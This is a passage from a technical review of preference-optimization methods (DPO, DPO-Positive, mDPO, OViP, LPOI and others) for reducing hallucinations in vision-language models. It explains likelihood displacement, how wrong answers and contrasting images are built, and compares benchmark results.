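In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, which they call likelihood displacement, in language models without images. They trained models to prefer one single-word reply over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

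Part of the explanation lies in how a language model chooses a word. It computes a hidden vector from everything so far, and the score of each possible next token is the product of that vector with the token's own vector. To favour "four" over "six", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the difference between their vectors. Suppose, for illustration, that the vectors have only two numbers:

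- "four" is (3, 1);
- "six" is (4, 0);
- "several" is (0, 2).

The difference between "four" and "six" is (−1, 1). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the score of "four" by −3 + 1 = −2, that of "six" by −4 and that of "several" by +2. "Four" rises relative to "six", as the loss is designed to achieve, but "several" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors in favour of "four", so its score may rise or fall relative to "several" overall. A shift to "several" would make the answer vaguer, and a shift to "five" would make it wrong.

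*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of gradients, which give the direction in which each parameter must change to make an answer more likely. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

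$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

Training on an edited pair can lower the probability of the right answer. The two answers share most of their words, so their gradients are similar and mostly cancel, and the small difference that remains can push the probability up or down. The words before the edit don't directly affect the loss, but the model predicts them with the same parameters as the edited word, so training on that word can make them less likely too.

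Researchers disagree about whether small edits are the main cause of the fall in the chosen answers' log-probability. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025), which covers a Polish language model, describes the fall as a particular risk when the two answers differ very little. Razin and colleagues tested this idea by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different edit distances. Edit distance didn't predict the fall, and the average log-probability of the chosen answers rose in almost all groups.

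A measure based on hidden vectors predicted it much better. Let $A$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions of the chosen response, and $B$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES} = A \cdot B - A \cdot A = A \cdot (B - A)$$

The higher the score of a group of pairs, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. In the "six" pair, $A$ and $B$ are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero. For two dissimilar answers of similar length, it is usually negative. The score is probably positive for the white trails pair, whose rejected answer has 18 words and chosen answer has 8, because the longer answer adds more vectors to $B$ and most vectors point in similar directions. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses. The "six" pair thus carries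 more risk of such a fall than a pair of unrelated sentences of equal length, but perhaps less than the white trails pair.

One reply to the objection is DPO-Positive, a version of DPO that adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form given by Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\ -h(y_w))\big)\Big)\Big]$$

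where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $h(y_w)$ is zero or positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO.

If the log-ratios are −1 for "four planes" and −6 for "six planes", with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2.5$, the DPO margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. DPO-Positive lowers the margin to 0.1 × (5 − 2.5) = 0.25 and raises the loss to 0.58. To bring the loss back to 0.47, the model could raise the correct answer's log-ratio from −1 to about −0.29, which is a much smaller change than the alternative of lowering the wrong answer's from −6 to −8.5.

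Ociepa and colleagues write the formula with the penalty outside the bracket that $\beta$ multiplies. At their settings of $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$, the penalty is 20 times as strong as it would be inside the bracket, so a value of $\lambda$ from one paper may not suit code based on the other. They adopted DPO-Positive after trying several alternatives, but they were training a text model, with pairs chosen largely to teach a preferred style.

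While the penalty is active, it also partly undoes the cancellation, because the words before the edit are part of $h(y_w)$ and the penalty has no matching term for the rejected response. Training then raises the probability of "There are" along with that of "four". This effect ends once the whole answer is as likely as it was under the reference model, which limits how much it can strengthen a wording cue.

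Cho and colleagues argue that DPO-Positive doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model can still lower the loss indefinitely by making the rejected response ever less likely. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much that can help. It replaces the rejected response's probability under the model in training with a weighted average of that probability and the one under the reference model:

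$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \mu\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1 - \mu)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, the average never falls below half the reference probability, so further progress has to come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that if there is a single pair and the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1 - \mu$ of its original probability.

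A simpler remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. According to Cho and colleagues, with common settings this term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. This could suit VaPR poorly, since fine-tuning on its chosen responses alone lowered benchmark scores.

Wadhawan and colleagues trained their models with ordinary DPO, and most of their benchmark scores rose, so any displacement did not do widespread damage. Developers can't detect displacement from reward accuracy, because a pair can count as correct even when both answers have become less likely. They have to record the log-probability of the chosen responses separately during training.

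## Taking wrong answers from the model's own mistakes

GPT-4o wrote VaPR's wrong answers without information about the mistakes LLaVA or Qwen tends to make. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *OViP* that edited negatives often don't match a model's real errors, so training on them achieves little. The alternative is an on-policy negative, a rejected response that the model being trained produces.

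Suppose the model, in the sentence about the planes, gives "six" a probability of 0.20 and "forty" a probability of 0.0001, and training lowers the rejected word's log-ratio by 3. "Six" falls to 0.01, so a mistake the model made one time in five now happens one time in a hundred. "Forty" falls to 0.000005, which makes no noticeable difference. Both changes add the same amount to the DPO margin. VaPR's penalty list may produce more edits like "forty", because it bars the values the editor uses most. For example, VLMs probably don't often call a living room turquoise by mistake.

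In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about chosen answers. They argue that if the reference model gives the chosen answer almost no probability, the answer's implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ grows without limit and the pair's weight in DPO falls to zero. They overlook that the model in training starts as a copy of the reference model, so the ratio starts at 1 and the weight at 0.5, however unlikely the answer is.

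They also measured how far pairs agree with the base model's own preferences. RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs averaged −58.5, and 68.3% of them were negative. Both kinds of pair that they had the model generate had positive averages. The measure's large values suggest that it adds up log-probabilities over tokens. If so, length may explain part of RLHF-V's negative average, since its chosen answers are usually longer than its rejected ones.

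Nam and Jeong (2026) point out in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* that a model's answers may follow language patterns even when it has the image, so two sampled answers may not differ in anything visual.

### Hiding the image or the question

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, provoke mistakes by hiding part of the input. They start with the RLAIF-V preference pairs and have LLaVA-1.5-7B generate two more responses for each question, one without the image and one without the text. In their example, the image shows a polar bear and the question is whether the bear is white. Without the image, the model answers that the bear is brown. Without the question, it describes the bear's profile. They add both responses to the data as rejected responses and call the resulting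 dataset RLAIF-V-Bias.

Only the image contradicts the "brown" answer. The description is easier to reject, since a text-only model can tell that it doesn't answer the question.

Some of these rejected responses are correct. If the photograph shows a brown bear, a model that guesses "brown" without the image is right. The team labelled 100 samples by hand and found that accidentally correct answers tended to have smaller log-probability margins than real mistakes. Their loss, noise-aware preference optimization (NaPO), reduces the influence of pairs that the model disagrees with:

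$$L_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - \sigma(m)^q}{q}$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the DPO loss. For other values, each pair's DPO weight is multiplied by $\sigma(m)^q$. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.9, while NaPO with $q = 0.5$ gives it 0.28. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but a correct label with the same low probability loses the same share of its weight.

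The method adjusts $q$ during training according to the average margin $\bar m$ in a batch, with $q = 1 - \sigma(\alpha \bar m)$. For answers written without the question, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so even a margin of 3 only lowers $q$ from 0.50 to 0.49. For answers written without the image, the method uses a margin averaged over tokens and a larger $\alpha$. Replacing the averaged margin with the summed margin lowered a language-prior score from 36.4 to 22.2. The published formula doesn't explain this drop, because $q$ should hardly change with either margin. The code may scale margins differently, or scores may vary considerably between runs.

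VLind-Bench tests whether models resist common sense and language priors when the image contradicts them. Object HalBench checks descriptions for objects that aren't in the image.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLind-Bench, commonsense bias (higher is better) | VLind-Bench, language priors (higher is better) | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V with DPO | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
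| RLAIF-V-Bias with DPO in place of NaPO | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| RLAIF-V-Bias with NaPO, reduced to RLAIF-V's size | 51.3 | 40.9 | 28.3 |
| RLAIF-V-Bias with NaPO, all data | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7 |

The third row shows that the improvement doesn't depend on having more data, although that run differs from the first in its loss as well as its pairs. Adding only the answers written without the question lowered the hallucination rate to 26.3%, compared with 28.0% when only those written without the image were added. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning to answer the question asked. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, the model trained with the full method also mentioned more of the objects present, so it didn't reduce hallucinations by saying less. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which was trained for one epoch instead of four, gained only 4 to 5 points on VLind-Bench.

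### Sampling answers during training

RLAIF-V-Bias contains mistakes that the model made before training, some of which it may stop making as it improves. OViP, short for online vision-language preference learning, collects new ones throughout training:

1. The current model writes 16 answers to a question about an image.
2. A language model scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.
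3. A pair qualifies if the score gap exceeds both a fixed minimum and twice the standard deviation of the 16 scores. The better answer must also score above one threshold and the worse answer below another. If all 16 are poor, the reference answer becomes the chosen response.
4. A language model identifies differences in objects, attributes and positions, and describes a scene that would fit the wrong answer. An image generator then draws it. For "six planes", it would draw six planes.

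Training applies the DPO loss to the two answers and a second loss to the two images. The second loss rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely with the real image than with the other image.

The selection rule does not account for length or style. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs, so developers could also require the two answers in each pair to have similar lengths, though fewer pairs would then qualify. Some scores may also be wrong, because an answer can lose points for a true detail that the reference answer omits.

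Liu, Wang and colleagues compared sampling the model's answers during training with collecting them beforehand and keeping them fixed. Sampling during training scored at least 4 points higher on an index that adds up improvements on five hallucination benchmarks, each contributing roughly 0 to 2 points. This held for DPO alone and for the full OViP loss. Models trained on fixed data got worse on the index in a second round, so even a model's own mistakes become less useful as training data once the model has changed.

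The pattern was similar for the generated images. The index was 10.88 with images created during training, 9.23 with images prepared in advance and 9.76 with random crops of the original. Generating an image of the wrong answer therefore worked better than cropping only when the answer was recent.

OViP's results also show why a hallucination rate alone can mislead. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned more of the objects in AMBER's images when trained with OViP than with DPO on fixed pairs (51.1% vs. 48.9%), but more of its answers on Object HalBench contained a hallucination (33.2% vs. 26.6%).

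### Answers from better and worse views

P²-DPO makes the two answers depend on the image to different degrees. Zhang, Li and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B often attends to the right part of an image and still answers incorrectly. They use the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each image patch, to locate and crop that region. The reference model then generates two kinds of pair:

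- For the first, it writes the chosen answer with the image and the crop, and the rejected answer with that region partly erased.
- For the second, it writes the rejected answer with random noise added to the image. The chosen answer comes from the clean image, with a decoding rule that favours words the clean image supports.

The decoding rule computes each word's score as $1.1\,z_{\text{clean}} - 0.1\,z_{\text{noisy}}$. If "four" scores 5 with the clean image and 3 with the noisy one, its combined score is 5.2. A word that scores 5 with both images stays at 5.

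The first kind of pair may contain a style cue, because the chosen answer comes from a specially written prompt and the rejected one from the ordinary prompt. A better view also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Qwen3-Max, a language model, compared the 5,733 raw pairs with human-written answers and judged 510 pairs invalid. The team's filter, which uses fluency and log-probability margins, removed 287 pairs, including 236 of those 510. The other 274 made up about 5% of the final data.

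P²-DPO adds a calibration loss to ordinary DPO. For a model $\pi$, let the gain $G_\pi(y)$ be the log-probability of answer $y$ with the image and crop, minus its log-probability with the region erased. The loss is

$$L_{\text{cal}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(G_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - G_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

The second gain comes from the frozen reference model, so it is constant for each pair. The model being trained can lower the loss only by making the chosen answer depend more on the region. Making that answer's wording more probable everywhere doesn't help, because the same words appear in both terms of the first gain.

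The experiments used questions and images from RLHF-V, which makes it possible to compare self-made pairs with human corrections on similar amounts of data. POPE consists of yes/no questions about objects, and HallusionBench tests whether a model's answers follow the image or misleading expectations.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE (F1) | HallusionBench (question accuracy) | AMBER, answers with a hallucination (%) |
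|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 85.1 | 13.9 | 36.4 |
| DPO on RLHF-V | 86.4 | 16.7 | 34.5 |
| P²-DPO without the calibration loss | 86.2 | 23.6 | 33.1 |
| P²-DPO | 87.4 | 26.4 | 26.7 |

Much of P²-DPO's advantage seems to come from the calibration loss, because without it the self-made pairs do about as well as the human corrections on POPE and AMBER, and better on HallusionBench. The ablation table gives 29.3% for the full method on AMBER instead of 26.7%, so the loss may contribute less there than the table suggests. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, P²-DPO lowered the AMBER rate by only 0.9 points.

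### Whether text edits give a weak visual signal

Zhang, Li and colleagues also argue that correcting an answer's text after the model has generated it hardly trains the parameters that process the image. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to those parameters. The DPO update to these parameters is proportional to $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$. By their argument, the gradients cancel if the two answers depend on the image in nearly the same way, but a larger difference remains if one answer comes from a clear view and the other from a degraded one.

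| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Some parameters mainly process the image and others mainly language | Assumed |
| The update to the visual parameters is proportional to $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ | Proved by differentiating the DPO loss |
| Answers that depend more on the image have larger gradients | Assumed, though the main text calls it a proposition |
| An editor without the image can't add information about it | Proved with a standard result of information theory |
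| A small edit changes the gradient only slightly | Follows from an assumption that gradients vary smoothly |
| Answers from a degraded image depend less on the image | Assumed |
| Pairs from clear and degraded views have a gradient difference above a certain minimum | Proved from the assumptions |
| Pairs that imply more different visual features carry more information about the visual parameters | Heuristic, and labelled as such |

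The proof gives an upper limit for edited pairs and a lower limit for pairs from two views, but it doesn't show that the lower limit is larger than the upper one, which is the comparison that matters.

VaPR meets the condition that the editor works without the image, but with the roles of the two answers reversed, because GPT-4o turns a correct answer into a wrong one. By the same information-theoretic result, the rejected answer then can't contain more information about the image than the chosen one, as the argument recommends. RLHF-V doesn't meet the condition, because its annotators needed the image to correct the answers.

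A larger gradient difference isn't necessarily more useful. The answer with white trails probably produces a larger difference than the "six" sentence, but most of that difference has nothing to do with counting planes. According to this argument, cancellation is a weakness, but the same cancellation removes the effect of shared wording in VaPR's pairs.

### Reducing the weight of unlikely wrong answers

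Training against a wrong answer that the model already finds improbable, such as "forty", may do harm as well as waste an example. *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability towards the most likely one. Suppose the next word is "four" with probability 0.70, "several" with 0.29 and "forty" with 0.01. A gradient step of size 1 against "forty" lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.70 and 0.29. The probabilities become 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002. "Forty" loses less than one percentage point, while "four" gains eight, mostly from "several". If "four" is also wrong, the step has made that mistake more likely.

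In DPO, the chosen answer also affects the scores. Where both answers have the same preceding words, the proportional changes cancel, so the step raises the score of "four" and lowers the score of "forty" by equal amounts. The edited word in a VaPR pair therefore avoids this effect, but the effect can still arise after the edit and throughout most of two separately sampled answers.

Their method, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a weight $w$:

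$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_0}{\tau}\right), \qquad L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(h(y_w) - w\,h(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_0$ is a threshold, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes. With $\ell_0 = -2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, an average of −1 gives a weight of 0.88 and an average of −4 gives 0.02.

The average can hide a single implausible word. If the other seven words in the planes sentence have log-probabilities of −0.3 each, the average is −0.46 with "six" and −1.41 with "forty". The weights are 0.96 and 0.76, so the "forty" sentence keeps most of its influence. The difference between the weights would be smaller in a longer description.

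An earlier stage fine-tunes the model on correct answers, with a penalty on wrong ones. According to the paper, the penalty keeps wrong answers from becoming too unlikely. The published formula does the reverse, applying the penalty when wrong answers are too likely and removing it once they are unlikely enough.

According to the introduction, the negatives come mainly from the model itself, but in the main experiments GPT-4o created them by making small changes to accurate captions. The results are therefore evidence about reweighting edited negatives. The results come from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is far larger than the models in most of this research. CIDEr measures similarity to human captions, and MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning with images.

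| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-72B | COCO captions (CIDEr) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 |
| CW-DPO with a constant weight | 141.5 | 73.6 |
| CW-DPO without removing very easy negatives | 137.4 | 73.4 |
| CW-DPO without the first stage | 137.6 | 71.8 |

On captions, removing very easy negatives and the first stage each mattered much more than adjusting the weight for every answer.

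### Edited and sampled errors compared

None of these experiments changes the source of the wrong answers while keeping the questions, number of pairs and loss the same. Wadhawan and colleagues came close by comparing equal numbers of VaPR and SIMA pairs, but SIMA's pairs include duplicates and were labelled by the model itself, so the comparison can't show how well carefully labelled samples of the model's own answers would work.

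*Teaching with Lies* (2025) compares the two sources in a text-only model, Llama-3.2 3B, and reports that crafted hallucinations worked better as rejected responses than the model's own failed answers. However, the model's task was to detect hallucinations, which doesn't require it to stop producing them.

Another approach edits the model's own answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) introduces OPA-DPO, in which GPT-4V makes minimal corrections to sentences the model got wrong. DPO then starts from a model fine-tuned on the corrected answers and the reference answers, so the corrections are no longer unlikely for the reference model.

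The table combines hallucination rates from Nam and Jeong, object coverage from Liu, Wang and colleagues, and averages calculated from ten benchmark scores that Wadhawan and colleagues report. All figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | How it obtains the two answers | AMBER, answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, objects mentioned (%) | Ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 36.8 | 50.0 | 43.8 |
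| HA-DPO | GPT-4 corrects an answer and rephrases both | 30.9 | 49.4 | 43.7 |
| POVID | GPT-4V inserts errors, and noise provokes others | 28.7 | – | 44.8 |
| RLAIF-V | Sampling and scoring | 15.8 | 49.8 | 43.2 |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V corrects the model's own answers | 13.7 | 45.2 | – |

The methods closest to the model's own answers have the lowest hallucination rates, while POVID has the best average on broader tests. OPA-DPO's low rate is probably due in part to its model mentioning fewer objects, but omission can't explain much of RLAIF-V's low rate. The methods also differ in dataset size, questions and training rounds, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of where the errors come from. HSA-DPO corrects answers, while SENTINEL samples them and checks for objects with detectors, but their hallucination rates on LLaVA-1.5-13B are nearly equal, at 12.2% and 11.9%.

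Nam and Jeong lowered the 7B model's rate to 9.6% using answers sampled from the model itself. They have the model caption an image several times, generate new pictures from the captions, and ask a judge which objects recur across the original and new pictures. The model then writes several answers with the list of these objects as a hint, and the judge picks the best-grounded and worst-grounded answers. Both come from the same model and prompt, which removes one source of style cues, but the judge could still favour longer answers.

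### Editing the model's own correct answers

One could combine the two approaches by using the model's confident answers as the chosen responses and having an editor change one fact in each to make the rejected response. Both answers would then have the model's own style and nearly the same length, and their shared opening would cancel in the loss. The editor could also choose a wrong value that the model gives some probability, such as "six" instead of "forty".

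A confident answer can still be wrong, though. If the model confidently calls the polar bear brown, an editor without the image might change "brown" to "white" and use the result as the rejected answer, even though it is the true one. Developers would have to check each chosen answer against a reference answer or the image. Even then, the model has little to learn from questions it already answers confidently and correctly. The most useful pairs probably come from questions that the model answers correctly in some samples and wrongly in others.

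## Pairs in which the image decides the answer

Two different answers always differ in their text, even if only by one word. An image-contrast pair removes this difference by using the same question and answer with two images, only one of which fits the answer. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" could appear once with a photograph of four planes and once with a photograph of two. Because the sentence is the same both times, a model can't tell from the text alone which combination is correct.

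In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed adding such pairs to ordinary DPO after an experiment with missing images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, the first release of VLFeedback, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did as well as the other or slightly better. Wang and colleagues call this problem "unconditional preference" because the model learns which answer to prefer without regard to the image.

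The experiment covers one small model and one benchmark. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the images could have contributed only a small improvement. But the result is consistent with the text-only tests, in which reward models predicted most VLFeedback labels without images.

### One answer and two images

Let $h(y, v)$ be the log-ratio of answer $y$ when the model receives image $v$. Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the original image $v_w$:

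$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(h(y_w, v_w) - h(y_l, v_w)\big)\Big)$$

The loss that Wang and colleagues add compares the chosen answer with itself, given the original image and a less suitable one, $v_l$:

$$L_{\text{img}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(h(y_w, v_w) - h(y_w, v_l)\big)\Big)$$

The earlier split of the implicit reward into a text part $t(q, y)$ and an image part $g(v, q, y)$ shows what changes. In $L_{\text{img}}$ the text part is the same on both sides and cancels, so the margin is

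$$g(v_w, q, y_w) - g(v_l, q, y_w)$$

A general preference for short answers, or for sentences that open with "There are", adds nothing to this margin. The model can lower the loss only by responding differently to the two images.

As with ordinary DPO, though, the loss can fall even while the correct answer becomes less likely. The full method, mDPO, therefore includes an anchor term for the chosen answer:

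$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w, v_w) - \delta\big)$$

Wang and colleagues set $\delta = 0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor loss is 0.74 at a log-ratio of −1 and 0.60 at a log-ratio of 2. Both the anchor and DPO-Positive's penalty make the answer's wording more likely along with its content, but the anchor keeps doing this after the answer is as likely as it was under the reference model, which is where the penalty stops.

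The total loss is $L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\text{img}} + L_{\text{anchor}}$. The model can still use text cues to lower $L_{\text{DPO}}$. The image pairs add a task that the model can't solve with those cues, but they don't remove the cues from the data.

The table shows results for Bunny with different parts of the loss and different ways of making the second image.

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination (%) |
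|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image pairs | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO, second image chosen at random | 2.81 | 40.7 |
| mDPO, standard image augmentations | 2.82 | 32.3 |
| mDPO, crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| mDPO, crop of 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image pairs helped more than the anchor, and the two together helped most. Using unrelated images in the pairs raised the MMHalBench score but did not improve descriptions beyond what DPO and the anchor had achieved. This makes sense, because the model can reject "four planes" for an unrelated image, such as a kitchen, without counting anything.

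On MMHalBench, scores rose most on questions with a false premise about the image, from 1.50 after DPO to 4.17 after mDPO. The counting score rose from 2.50 to 3.50, while the score on questions about attributes fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.08. Some of the reduction in hallucinations came with omissions. On AMBER, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the objects present after mDPO, compared with 74.1% after DPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned 52.4% after mDPO, slightly more than before any preference training, and the share of its answers containing a hallucination still fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

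### When a crop leaves all four planes visible

A random crop is cheap because it needs no detector, generator or second photograph. But no step checks whether the answer has become false.

Suppose the photograph of the four planes is 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, and the planes fill a block 200 wide and 100 high in the centre. A crop of 500 by 200 pixels keeps 20% of the picture. A randomly placed crop of this size covers the full width of the block 60% of the time and the full height a third of the time, so one crop in five shows all four planes.

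"There are four planes visible in the image" is as true of such a crop as of the original, but the loss treats the crop as the wrong image. If training brings the log-ratios to +2 for the original and −3 for the crop, the loss falls to 0.47, and the model becomes about a twentieth as likely to give this correct answer for the crop. Both pictures show the same number of planes, so the model must be distinguishing them by something else, such as the framing or the size of the planes.

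If the crop instead removes a fifth of the picture from the left or right, all four planes are always visible. The mDPO paper's phrase, "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", could describe either procedure. *Re-Align* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes mDPO as masking 20% of the visual tokens, which is closer to removing a fifth of the picture. But Wang and colleagues write in the mDPO paper that the crop leaves too little visual information, which better fits keeping less than a fifth.

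False labels of this kind are probably rarer for long descriptions, because a crop is likely to remove at least one of the many things described. But most of the description may still be true of the cropped image, and the training loss lowers the probability of all of it.

### Covering the object that matters

*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) selects an object to cover in the image. A small detector looks for objects named in the first sentence of the chosen answer, then in the question, then in the rest of the answer. The method covers the selected object's bounding box and draws a red circle around it. Another VLM, Idefics2-8B, then tries to answer from the covered image. If it still gives the right answer, perhaps because the surroundings reveal it, the method tries a different object.

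The method also creates intermediate images. With a list of five, the covered share of the box is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Let $v_1$ be the uncovered image, $v_K$ the fully covered one, and $S_k = \beta\, h(y_w, v_k)$. The loss rewards the model for ranking the images by how much of the object they show:

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{S_j}}$$

Each factor is the probability that image $k$ comes first among those that remain. With three images and equal scores, all six orders are equally likely, so the loss is $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. Scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 lower it to 1.45.

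The ranking doesn't always match the facts. Covering one plane already makes "four planes" false for the visible part of the image, and covering two more doesn't make it any more false. Covering a quarter of the coat leaves "the person is wearing a red coat" true, but the loss still trains the model to give that answer a lower probability.

The full LPOI loss also includes the DPO loss and the anchor term from mDPO. When trained on the same 10,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 42.3% of its answers on Object HalBench with DPO, 30.7% with mDPO and 24.3% with LPOI. On MMHalBench, mDPO and LPOI both scored 2.40.

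Pesaran zadeh and colleagues tested the parts of their loss separately on Idefics2-8B, trained on 5,000 pairs with lists of three images. The model scored 2.62 on MMHalBench before training, 2.50 after training on the ranked images alone, 2.56 with the anchor added and 2.74 with the full loss. Image comparisons alone therefore didn't improve its answers. They indicate when the chosen answer should be unlikely, but ordinary answer pairs are still needed to supply a wrong answer for the model to avoid.

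Longer lists seemed to help. The share of hallucinated answers on Object HalBench fell from 7.3% with three images to 5.3% with five. Wang and colleagues evaluated 300 answers on this benchmark, and the LPOI percentages are consistent with the same number, so the difference is about six answers.

### Retrieving or editing a second photograph

Covered objects rarely occur in ordinary photographs. Xing and colleagues instead search the training set for a picture similar to the original, and use it for both the second image and the wrong answer:

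1. A VLM writes the chosen answer for the original image.
2. GPT-4o mini removes the words that name objects, attributes or relationships.
3. A VLM fills the gaps while looking at the similar picture.
4. If the completed answer differs enough from the chosen one, it becomes the rejected response and the similar picture becomes $v_l$.

For the planes, the search might find a photograph of another air show, and the model might fill the gap with "six". Both answers would then share most of their wording, and each would fit one of the photographs. The fourth step also gives some evidence that the chosen answer is false for the second photograph, although a model could fill the gap differently by mistake. The paper's text describes the similarity test as above, but its pseudocode reverses the test and accepts answers that are close to the chosen one.

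The rDPO loss is $L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\text{img}}$ without an anchor. In the main ablation, Xing and colleagues isolated the effect of the image loss by training on the same data with and without it. The gains were modest. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image loss raised accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 66.3% to 68.1%, but the score on the hardest part of POPE stayed at 85.2. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, the score on the easiest part of POPE rose from 88.9 to 90.6.

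A third option is to edit or generate the picture. *V-DPO* (2024) uses a synthetic dataset in which some pairs contrast answers and others contrast images. The method learned particularly well from the image contrasts. According to Pesaran zadeh and colleagues, it relies on diffusion models, which need considerable computing power to generate images. They list its published AMBER rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B as 30.8%, compared with 26.4% for LPOI, but the training data differed. *HII-DPO* (2026) also generates images, using counterfactual ones designed to provoke hallucinations.

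An edit can change exactly one fact, for instance by removing one of four planes and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. A retrieved photograph is more natural, but it also differs in background, light and viewpoint, and the model could use any of these instead of the number of planes.

### Several wrong images at once

One wrong image tests only one kind of difference. A model that learns to reject "four planes" for a picture of six may still accept it for a picture of four birds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore compare the original with three other images. Their method, MISP-DPO, uses the loss

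$$L_{\text{multi}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{a_i}\Big), \qquad a_i = \beta\big(h(y_w, v_i) - h(y_w, v_w)\big)$$

to which it adds ordinary DPO. With one wrong image, the formula is the same as $L_{\text{img}}$. With three, each wrong image's share of the gradient is $e^{a_i}$ divided by the sum. If the values are −2, −2 and 0, the third image gets 79% of the weight, so training concentrates on the image that the model still confuses with the original.

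The wrong images are photographs from COCO, a large public collection. To select them, the method represents each image together with the question as a vector and computes how each candidate's vector differs from the original's. It then passes these differences through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector down into a small number of active features. The method favours candidates whose differences are large, hard for the autoencoder to reconstruct and unlike those of the images already selected.

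This selection doesn't check whether the answer is false for the selected images. In one of the paper's examples, the original image shows a fruit cake, and some of the selected images also contain the cake, though not as the main subject.

Li, Wang and colleagues trained on RLHF-V's human corrections. They tested on several benchmarks, including MMVP, which uses pairs of images with nearly identical CLIP embeddings.

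| Model and training | MMHalBench, answers with a hallucination (%) | HallusionBench (accuracy) | MMVP (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 51.0 | 47.7 | 60.7 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 55.6 | 62.7 |
| mDPO | 49.8 | 47.3 | 58.3 |
| Three random images | 36.5 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
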